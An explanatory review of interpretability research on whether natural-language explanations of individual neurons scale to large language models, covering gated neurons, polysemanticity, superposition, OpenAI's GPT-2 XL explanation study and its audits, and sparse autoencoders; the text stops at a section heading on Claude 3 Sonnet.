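# Whether Neuron-Level Explanations Scale to Large Language Models

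## Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers do. One of its oldest ideas is to describe, in a sentence or two each, what the network's smallest working parts, its neurons, do.

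The idea had early successes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2012 to 2021 that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. Opinion began to turn around 2020. Researchers kept finding neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, a new theory explained why such neurons should be expected, and language models became too large for anyone to examine their neurons one at a time. Much of the field moved to other units of analysis. Work from 2025 and 2026 has reopened the question, and judging that work requires exact definitions, starting with the definition of a neuron.

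### The gated neuron and its two poles

Most current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a vector that the model keeps for each token, called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) defines the residual stream as the running sum of the outputs of all components so far, starting from the vector that represents the token itself. Each block takes its input from the stream, and after the last layer the model turns the stream into scores for the next token.

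The neurons sit inside the MLP block. In most recent models a neuron has three vectors of weights, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. Let x be the residual stream at one token, after a normalising step that fixes its overall size. The neuron computes

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the block adds h × w to the residual stream. The dot product g·x measures how far x points along g. SiLU is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The number h is the neuron's activation. A layer has thousands of neurons, and its output is simply the sum of their contributions h × w. *Prox* (2026), a paper on activation sparsity, describes this design, SwiGLU, as the most widely adopted of the gated kinds and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples.

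When g·x is 3, SiLU gives 2.86. If u·x is 2, the activation is then about 5.7, and the block adds 5.7 times w to the stream. If u·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the block subtracts the same amount. When g·x is −6, SiLU gives about −0.01, and the neuron has almost no effect at typical values of u·x. A gated neuron can therefore add or subtract its output vector, whereas an older neuron with a single input vector and the ReLU function (which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero) can only add it.

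That is why a gated neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. The term comes from the 2026 debate, where the pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines it this way. An example from *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) shows what the two poles might be doing. Suppose that g points along "a verb comes next", and that u and w both point along "the next token is *review*". When a verb is likely and the stream already leans towards *review*, the activation is positive and the neuron adds more of *review*. When a verb is likely and the stream leans away from *review*, the activation is negative and the neuron pushes the stream further away. A description that fits one pole may therefore leave the other unexplained.

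SiLU dips below zero for mildly negative inputs, reaching a minimum of about −0.28, so a slightly closed gate reverses the sign of the activation. For example, if g·x is −1 and u·x is 2, h is −0.54. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this dip makes a clear difference, although researchers often treat SiLU as if it were ReLU. They also point out that flipping the signs of both u and w changes the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's effect on the stream exactly the same. "Positive" and "negative" therefore have no meaning of their own, and there is no reason to expect the positive activations to be the important ones.

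### What an explanation of a neuron claims

An explanation of a neuron can describe what activates it, what effect it has on the model's output, or both. For example, an input explanation might be that the neuron fires on the names of rivers. Researchers can test this by checking whether it fires on those names and stays near zero elsewhere. An output explanation might be that the neuron makes the token "Colorado" more likely, which they can test by inspecting its output vector or by changing its activation and observing the model's predictions. An explanation that covers both also addresses how the neuron's effect follows from its input.

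A neuron's inputs and its effect on the output can suggest very different descriptions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The neuron adds the token "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would find password cracking and the New Testament and might well give up on explaining the neuron, even though its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The poles also matter here, because the gate is open only when the activation is negative. The neuron therefore adds w to the stream with its sign reversed, and anyone who inspected w as it stands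 would get the neuron's effect backwards.

### Why look at single neurons at all

The activations of a layer form a vector with one coordinate per neuron, but any coordinate system can describe the same vector. The argument for using the neurons' axes is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

The residual stream has no special axes. If you rotate it and rotate the weights around it to match, the model's outputs do not change, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. This is no longer true after an elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the rotated network computes something different. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume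 and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes that the architecture makes special a privileged basis, and they typically reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. SiLU and the coordinate-by-coordinate product in a gated layer also create a privileged basis.

It therefore matters where neurons are measured. The activations h, before the output vectors multiply them, have a privileged basis, but the block's output, the sum of all the h × w, lies in the coordinates of the residual stream and has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and other units used those outputs as the baseline. This put neurons at a disadvantage, so the comparisons provide little evidence about neurons themselves.

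A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. "Feature" is used loosely in this literature to mean roughly a property of the input, or a concept, that the model represents. Elhage and colleagues discuss three working definitions without committing to one. They treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether features line up with neurons, and they expected neurons in language models to match a clean feature only rarely.

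### Cats, cars and the 2020 essay

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described both the hope that neurons can be understood and the main difficulty. After studying individual neurons for thousands of hours, mainly in the image classifier InceptionV1, they concluded that the typical neuron is understandable, or failing that, some other direction in activation space. Their best example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. When they optimised an image to make one of these neurons fire, the image filled with curves. The photographs that activated the neuron most showed curves at the expected angle, and when they rotated those photographs, it stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle fired instead. They could read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights. They also set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much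 like the original.

Other neurons resisted. One unit, 4e:55, responds to the faces of cats, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. An obvious suspicion is that these have something in common which people overlook. AISafety.info, an introductory site, explains how to check, taking sleekness as the suspected property: a neuron for sleek things should also respond to snakes and ferrets, so these should turn up among images generated to excite it. For neurons like this one, only cats and cars turn up. Olah and colleagues saw whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts in their own optimised images, and concluded that the neuron was looking for these separately, "not some subtle shared feature". (Cammarata has since changed sides, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread this evidence.)

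A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A long description could list all four, so a single polysemantic neuron is only a minor problem. Connections between such neurons are harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which we can't tell apart by looking at the weight. This is a problem for any attempt to combine explanations of neurons into an explanation of the network.

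*Zoom In* also proposed a cause. A middle layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer has no clean car detector and instead spreads the car feature across a number of neurons that seem mostly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixing serves a purpose, since the network had already separated cars from everything else. Sharing neurons lets the network use fewer of them, and as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them from the pattern across the neurons. The paper calls this superposition.

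### Five features in two dimensions

More precisely, superposition now means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this. Their simplest network compresses a list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers, then approximately reconstructs the original. Each feature has a vector, and the compressed state is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. To reconstruct a feature's value, the network takes the dot product of the state with that feature's vector, adds a constant (the bias) and applies ReLU. Training sets the vectors and biases. When the network had two dimensions and five equally important features, each active on 5 percent of inputs, the five vectors settled into a regular pentagon.

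In an example small enough to work by hand, five vectors of length 1 point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for vectors two steps apart. An active feature has the value 1, so a bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the contribution of one active neighbour.

| Feature | Dot product, only 0° active | Output | Dot product, 0° and 144° active | Output |
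|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 0.69 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.31 |
| 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

When only the feature at 0 degrees is active, the readout detects that feature alone. The bias lowers the two neighbours from 0.309 to just below zero, and the two vectors on the far side already give negative values, so ReLU sets all four to zero. A purely linear readout would return nonzero values for these four inactive features. The bias also lowers the active feature's value from 1 to 0.69, and the trained networks compensate by changing the length of their vectors.

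When the features at 0 and 144 degrees are active together, their vectors add up to a vector of length 0.62 at 72 degrees, the direction of an inactive feature. Each active feature gets 1 from itself and −0.81 from the other, and the bias pushes the remaining 0.19 below zero. The inactive feature at 72 degrees gets 0.31 from each active feature, and this total stays above zero after the bias is added. So the readout misses both active features and returns an inactive one. When the features at 0 and 72 degrees are active, the readout returns both at almost exactly 1 and the rest at zero. Of the ten possible pairs, the readout correctly recovers the five that are neighbours and fails on the other five.

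Whether this scheme works depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then 77 percent of inputs contain none of them, 20 percent contain exactly one, and only about 2 percent contain two or more. If each were active half the time, 81 percent of inputs would contain two or more and the scheme would be useless. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in the networks they trained. Given five features of unequal importance that are always active, a network with two dimensions represents the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. As the features become rarer, the network represents more of them. If there is room, it also tends to place features that occur together at right angles, where they do not interfere. Features for cars and dogs, which seldom appear in the same photograph,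 are good candidates for sharing neurons.

The two axes of this space are its closest equivalent to neurons. The horizontal coordinates of the five vectors are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so the horizontal axis responds to all five features, positively to some and negatively to others. The vertical coordinates are 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95, so the vertical axis responds to four features, and it misses the fifth only because of how the pentagon happens to be oriented. Rotating the pentagon by ten degrees makes each axis respond to all five features without changing the dot products between the vectors, and therefore without changing the outputs. After the rotation, no feature lies along an axis, so someone who studied the axes one by one would describe two polysemantic units and never find the five features.

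The pentagon example differs from an MLP layer because the pentagon can rotate freely and so has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a version with a ReLU on the compressed layer, which gave it five neurons, and trained it on ten features. Many neurons aligned with single features, but as features became rarer, more neurons represented several. Both kinds could exist in the same network, so some neurons may still represent only one feature where superposition occurs.

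In 2022, it was unclear how much of this applied to language models. The features were synthetic and made rare by design, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". There were still good reasons to believe the hypothesis. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that are nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n, and a language model's vectors have thousands of dimensions. Most things a model might represent, such as a particular minor politician, are also absent from most text. If models do use these extra directions to represent features, individual neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers have to find the features' directions instead. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned features,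 are designed to do this.

### Polysemanticity and superposition are different things

Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to things that look unrelated. It does not establish superposition, which is the hypothesis that the representation as a whole holds more features than it has dimensions.

Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. For example, two features can lie at 45 and 135 degrees in the activation space of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but there are as many dimensions as features and the features don't interfere. Rotating the features by 45 degrees would align each with its own axis.

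Bricken and colleagues gave an example of polysemanticity that no rotation can remove. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on a quarter of inputs and splits its probability evenly among three tokens on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though the model has not stored the four features in overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, hoping to get monosemantic neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

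Tigges and colleagues observe that whether responses count as unrelated can depend on what one takes to be a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that becomes clear once one understands the computation they serve. The "John" neuron is a fair example.

A model can have superposition without polysemantic neurons, because the two can occur in different parts of it. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that a well-trained transformer working near its full capacity has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that the stream has a much greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's parameters into components, which found fewer live components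 in the MLP layers than there are neurons. In such a model, the stream would hold many features in superposition, while a neuron could respond to a single direction in the stream and have one clear function. Linsefors presents this as a current belief, and it is far from settled. But it does show that evidence of superposition in the residual stream is not, by itself, evidence against neuron-level explanations.

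### Three senses of scale

Shone and Dunlap list two complaints about neurons besides polysemanticity: the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact seems to involve many neurons at once. Both are relevant to whether explanations of neurons can "scale", which can mean at least three things.

One difficulty is the amount of work needed to describe every neuron. The work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and gated neurons may need two descriptions each, one for each pole. No team of people could do this for a large model, but a language model might, if each description takes little enough compute.

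Coverage is of little use if the descriptions are poor, so how their quality changes as models grow is a separate question. Tigges and colleagues describe two ways the descriptions could fail. Neurons might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short text to cover, or the texts might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly. Researchers usually test a description by giving only the text to a person or another model and measuring how well they can predict the neuron's activations. Descriptions of a larger model's neurons could do better on this test than those of a small model's if the neurons are more specialised, or worse if they respond to things that are harder to put into words.

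Even an accurate description of every neuron would not explain why the model gave a particular answer if that answer were the sum of thousands of tiny contributions. Researchers test how much of the model's behaviour particular neurons explain by ablation, which means setting some activations to zero or to their average and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged, and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Someone tracing a single answer would therefore have more neurons to examine in a larger model, despite the smaller percentage.

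## GPT-2 XL: a description for each of 307,200 neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then test each description. The work proved manageable for a model of this size, though its scale had seemed to rule the approach out. Most descriptions scored poorly, and scores were lower still for larger models. The result became a standard piece of evidence against neurons as units of explanation.

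GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. These are older, ungated neurons that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.17. Each neuron can therefore subtract very little of its output vector. It effectively acts in only one direction, so it is reasonable to ask for one description per neuron.

### Describe, simulate, correlate

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded the activations. For each neuron, GPT-4 received some of the twenty excerpts that activated the neuron most, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description. Random excerpts worked less well. In the next step, called simulation, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test text. The simulation score is the correlation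 between the predicted and real activations.

Let a be the real activation on a token and p the predicted one, and let ā and p̄ be their averages over all the tokens in the test. The score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relation between them. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so the simulator can use any scale. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which still uses this score, has its simulator predict activations on a scale from 0 to 10.

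The invented example below uses a neuron that GPT-4 has described as responding to "days of the week". Each word is one token, and the last column gives the score on all the excerpts up to and including that row.

| Excerpt | Real activations | Predicted activations | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop closes on Wednesday | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 1.00 |
| I found it on Google | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.84 |
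| Thursday is usually quiet here | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.55 |

After two excerpts, the averages are 1.6 and 1, the top of the fraction is 84, and the two sums at the bottom are 110.4 and 90. This gives 84 / 99.7, or 0.84, a high score even though the description misses "Google" completely. One false alarm, on "Thursday", then lowers the score to 0.55. The neuron and its description are the same in all three rows, so the score depends heavily on which excerpts are in the test.

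Most neurons are inactive on most text, which makes it hard to choose the excerpts. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give the example of a unit that responds only to mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, and so is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, leaving nothing to test the description against. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones.

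The researchers also used a more demanding test called ablation scoring. They replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measure how far the model's predictions move. They compare this with how far the predictions move when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A score of 1 means the simulated neuron is as good as the real one, and 0 means it is no better than the constant. This test is closer to what one wants from an explanation, because errors matter only as much as they change what the model does. It also took a lot of compute. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team found correlation a reasonable proxy and mostly used that.

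### Mostly low scores

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A better-known figure is that GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of variance that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling, so half the variance corresponds to a score of about 0.71. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data and found an average score of only 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3 percent of the variance.

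OpenAI described most of the high-scoring neurons as "not very interesting" and reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to understand. The team found some less trivial neurons, such as ones for similes, by comparing against baselines that use only individual tokens. It also found one that responds when a pattern breaks.

Scores fell in later layers. They also fell steeply as the model under study grew, which is the finding most relevant to scaling. OpenAI suggested that the two trends might be connected, since later layers may be harder to explain. A neuron in the first layers responds to little besides the current token and its neighbours, so an explanation such as "fires on the word *most*" is easy to write and to simulate. A neuron forty layers up can depend on anything the model has computed about the passage so far.

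The team also paid contractors to write descriptions, and GPT-4's were worse than theirs. It found three ways to raise the scores:

- GPT-4 could revise its descriptions. It proposed possible counterexamples, received the neuron's activations on them, and rewrote the description to fit.
- Larger and more capable explainers wrote better descriptions, although Atkinson and Feucht call the improvement slow.
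- Models trained with different activation functions had neurons that were easier to describe.

The first two gains, like the gap between GPT-4 and the contractors, mean that some of the missing score was due to the explainer. The third suggests that some was due to the neurons themselves, because it came from changing the network while keeping the method the same.

OpenAI later found that it had mistakenly run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of GELU from the original, according to the notes to its released code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. In GPT-2 Small, the resulting median error in an activation was 0.009, and only one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Errors of that size are unlikely to have caused the low scores.

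### An audit of the best descriptions

A low average score would matter less if GPT-4's best descriptions were reliable, because researchers could keep those and work on the rest. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random sample of 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such descriptions, while OpenAI had reported "over 1,000".

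They read each description as a strict claim that the neuron fires on all texts that fit the description and on no others. To check the "all" part, they had GPT-3.5 list twenty words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each. To check the "no others" part, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fits the description. They then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent valid, and threw out the bad and ambiguous ones.

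The neurons fired on 64 percent of the texts that matched their descriptions, and 50 percent of the texts on which they fired were matches. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two rates, averaged 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and descriptions scored zero, so the descriptions contain some information, but they are wrong often enough that Huang and colleagues thought it risky to build anything on them.

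The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. One neuron, described as "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when "on" came before them, and the days it missed tended to have no "on" in front, which is the pattern in the table above. Another, described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on "drastic" and "major". Of 100 descriptions that left some firing unexplained, at least six had this problem with opposites. Both neurons may well have a single coherent function that GPT-4 described badly. More often, though, the texts that the description failed to explain formed a coherent group with no visible connection to it, which looks like ordinary polysemanticity.

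These numbers look somewhat worse than they might, partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A faint response to an unrelated word therefore counted as much as a strong one, even though GPT-4 had written its descriptions from the strongest responses. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a description's simulation score and how well it did in their test, but every description in the sample had scored 0.8 or more, and a range that narrow would hide much of any relationship.

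Vague wording was also a problem. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is a general term followed by a narrower one, as in "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to 1995. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English.

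### Does the neuron carry the concept?

Huang and colleagues' second test checked whether the neurons play a causal role in how the model processes the concepts, because a neuron can fire on years without the model using it to infer anything about years.

The test copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. GPT-2 XL reliably completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The test records the neuron's activation during that run, then sets the neuron to that value while the model completes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that this task depends on.

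Huang and colleagues did this for common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions, which together accounted for about 80,000 of the descriptions. They tested each concept on two tasks that the model could already do, such as naming a country's capital or choosing the tense of a verb, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Since one neuron was unlikely to be enough, they swapped groups ranging from 1 percent of the neurons to all of them. They chose the groups by how confidently GPT-4's description linked a neuron to the concept, by how closely a neuron's activations tracked the concept's tokens in the test prompts, or at random.

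Using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. The only exception was numbers, where the descriptions beat chance but did far worse than the third method.

That is a serious failure of the descriptions, but we can infer less from it about the neurons. Choosing neurons by their activations worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect. This method had an unfair advantage because it used the test prompts themselves, but it shows that some neurons carry much more of a concept than others and that GPT-4's descriptions failed to pick them out.

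OpenAI also said in its summary that the descriptions cover only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects. It gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be making a capital letter more likely to come next or counting sentences.

The number of neurons needed to produce an effect is evidence against neurons themselves as units of explanation. Twenty percent of a layer is 1,280 neurons. In middle and later layers, Huang and colleagues saw causal effects only when they swapped neurons across several consecutive layers, and they found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Even perfect descriptions would have left a very long list of neurons contributing to each of these simple behaviours.

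### Why the strongest excerpts mislead

A description can score 0.8 and still be wrong often because the excerpts used for scoring may not include any counterexamples. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the description predicts is false. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake can only appear if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5 percent, and in the other 99.5 percent of cases the description can get a perfect score. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for describing features, also criticizes simulation scoring because random text is a weak source of counterexamples.

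Dropping the random excerpts would make the problem worse. Before 2023, researchers commonly showed people the inputs that activated a neuron most and asked whether a description fitted them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of the neuron's strong inputs that the description covers. The description "text" would get a perfect score because it covers every input.

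Researchers had reason to distrust the strongest examples two years before OpenAI's study. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual units in BERT, a language model from Google. For unit 221 of the last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have described the unit clearly and confidently, but the description would have depended on the collection.

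The annotators did not know whether each set of ten sentences was made up of top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top sets and in only 14 percent of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and a unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences in a collection that lie farthest along any given direction therefore tend to come from a cluster of similar sentences. They have something in common only because they are close together, and the direction need not represent what they share. Annotators made the problem worse by sometimes seeing patterns that were not there.

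They checked this with random directions, which looked meaningful 82 percent of the time, as often as the units did. Coherent top examples are therefore hardly any evidence that a unit represents something. The result is weaker evidence against MLP neurons than people sometimes assume, because the units were coordinates of BERT's final-layer output vector. That vector is much more like a residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, than like the hidden units of an MLP.

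One remedy is to look at the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five bands, from weak to strong activation, and counted how often common words appeared in each band. Within one collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for about a quarter of word-unit pairs, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some directions keep their meaning, but a researcher with a single collection could not tell which.

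Another remedy is to use a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this helps, especially for neurons that promote one particular next token, but concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest examples all came from one kind of text. The excerpts for GPT-2 XL came from its own training data, which is varied web text, so that study was probably less prone to the illusion than the work on BERT. But twenty excerpts out of 50,000 are only the top 0.04 percent, so if a neuron responds to two things, and somewhat more strongly to one, GPT-4 may never have seen the other.

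### The neurons or the method

A low simulation score can mean that a neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 missed the description, or that the simulator could not apply a good one. Simulators improved with size but remained below human performance. Readers have mostly assumed that the neurons have no short description. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, for example, cites the 5,203 neurons as a sign of how common polysemantic neurons are, even though it mainly argues that researchers should keep observations separate from the theories that explain them. OpenAI had more cautiously listed both polysemanticity and concepts that people have no words for as possible explanations.

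Chen's results make the low scores even harder to interpret. In OpenAI's files, the five top excerpts always come first. A rule that uses only this order, and not the text or the description, averages 0.227 on the 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's 0.16 with the descriptions. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, so 0.227 slightly overstates how well it works. A rule that used the neuron's true average activation on each excerpt, but nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288. A score of 0.16 therefore provides almost no evidence about how good a description is. Chen does not claim that the rankings are wrong, and a neuron that scored 0.8 is probably easier to describe than one that scored 0.1.

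The best evidence that the neurons themselves are the problem comes from another experiment in the original study. The team searched the activation space of layer 10 for directions that are easy to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to better fit the simulation, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The excerpts, prompts and scoring method therefore did not prevent GPT-4 from writing and simulating good descriptions when a direction was easy to describe.

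The size of that gap is weak evidence about which units the model uses, because the team chose the directions for being easy to describe.

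## From neurons to learned features: a one-layer model and what followed

Five months after OpenAI's study, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found directions that were easy to describe, using a method that did not optimize for ease of description. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to express the activations of a 512-neuron MLP layer in terms of more than 4,000 features. People found these features far easier to understand than the neurons, and much of the field turned from explaining neurons to training SAEs.

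### A dictionary for 512 neurons

For their study, Bricken and colleagues built a tiny language model with one transformer layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of varied text.

An SAE is a second network with a single hidden layer, usually much wider than its input. Let h be the vector of the 512 neurons' activations on one token. The SAE computes an activation f_i for each feature, and from these a reconstruction ĥ of the original vector:

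f_i = ReLU(e_i · (h − c) + b_i)

ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i

The formula for f_i is the encoder. It works like the readout in the pentagon example, with a dot product, a bias and a ReLU that turns weak responses into zero. The formula for ĥ is the decoder, which adds up the directions d_i of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. The list of directions is called a dictionary. The constant vector c shifts the activations before encoding and shifts them back afterwards. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

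L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared distance between h and ĥ measures reconstruction error. The sum of the activations is a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any one token, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Every d_i has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

This loss does not reward features for making sense or for having sensible effects on the model's output, so either property is evidence in their favour. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE, which is about as powerful as an MLP layer, partly because more powerful algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot access. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

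One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which its activation is above 5. Setting the feature to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron is as specific to Arabic. The neuron that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part, and the feature's direction has a component of at least 0.1 along 27 neurons. Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are natural candidates for sharing neurons because they seldom occur together. The same model contains the neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text, which also seldom appear in the same passage.

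### The blinded rating

The Arabic feature was hand-picked. To find out how interpretable a typical feature is, team member Adam Jermyn rated features and neurons without being told which were which. He scored each unit out of 14: up to 3 points for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the text that activated the unit, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens the unit made more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. The texts came from evenly spaced bands across each unit's range of activation, not just from the strongest examples, and he scored each band separately.

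The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature band scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

One rater, from the team that built the method, scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons. Despite the blinding, the rater may have been able to tell features from neurons, because features are active far less often. But the gap is too wide for a little bias to explain, and features also did better in an automated test. Claude received a description of a unit and had to distinguish tokens that the unit makes more likely from random ones. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

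There were eight times as many features as neurons, an advantage the ratings don't account for. Each neuron was given only one interpretation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that gives a unit several descriptions, which is more accurate than a single vague phrase. For one MLP neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, the descriptions are quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

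### Claude 3 Sonnet and the open models

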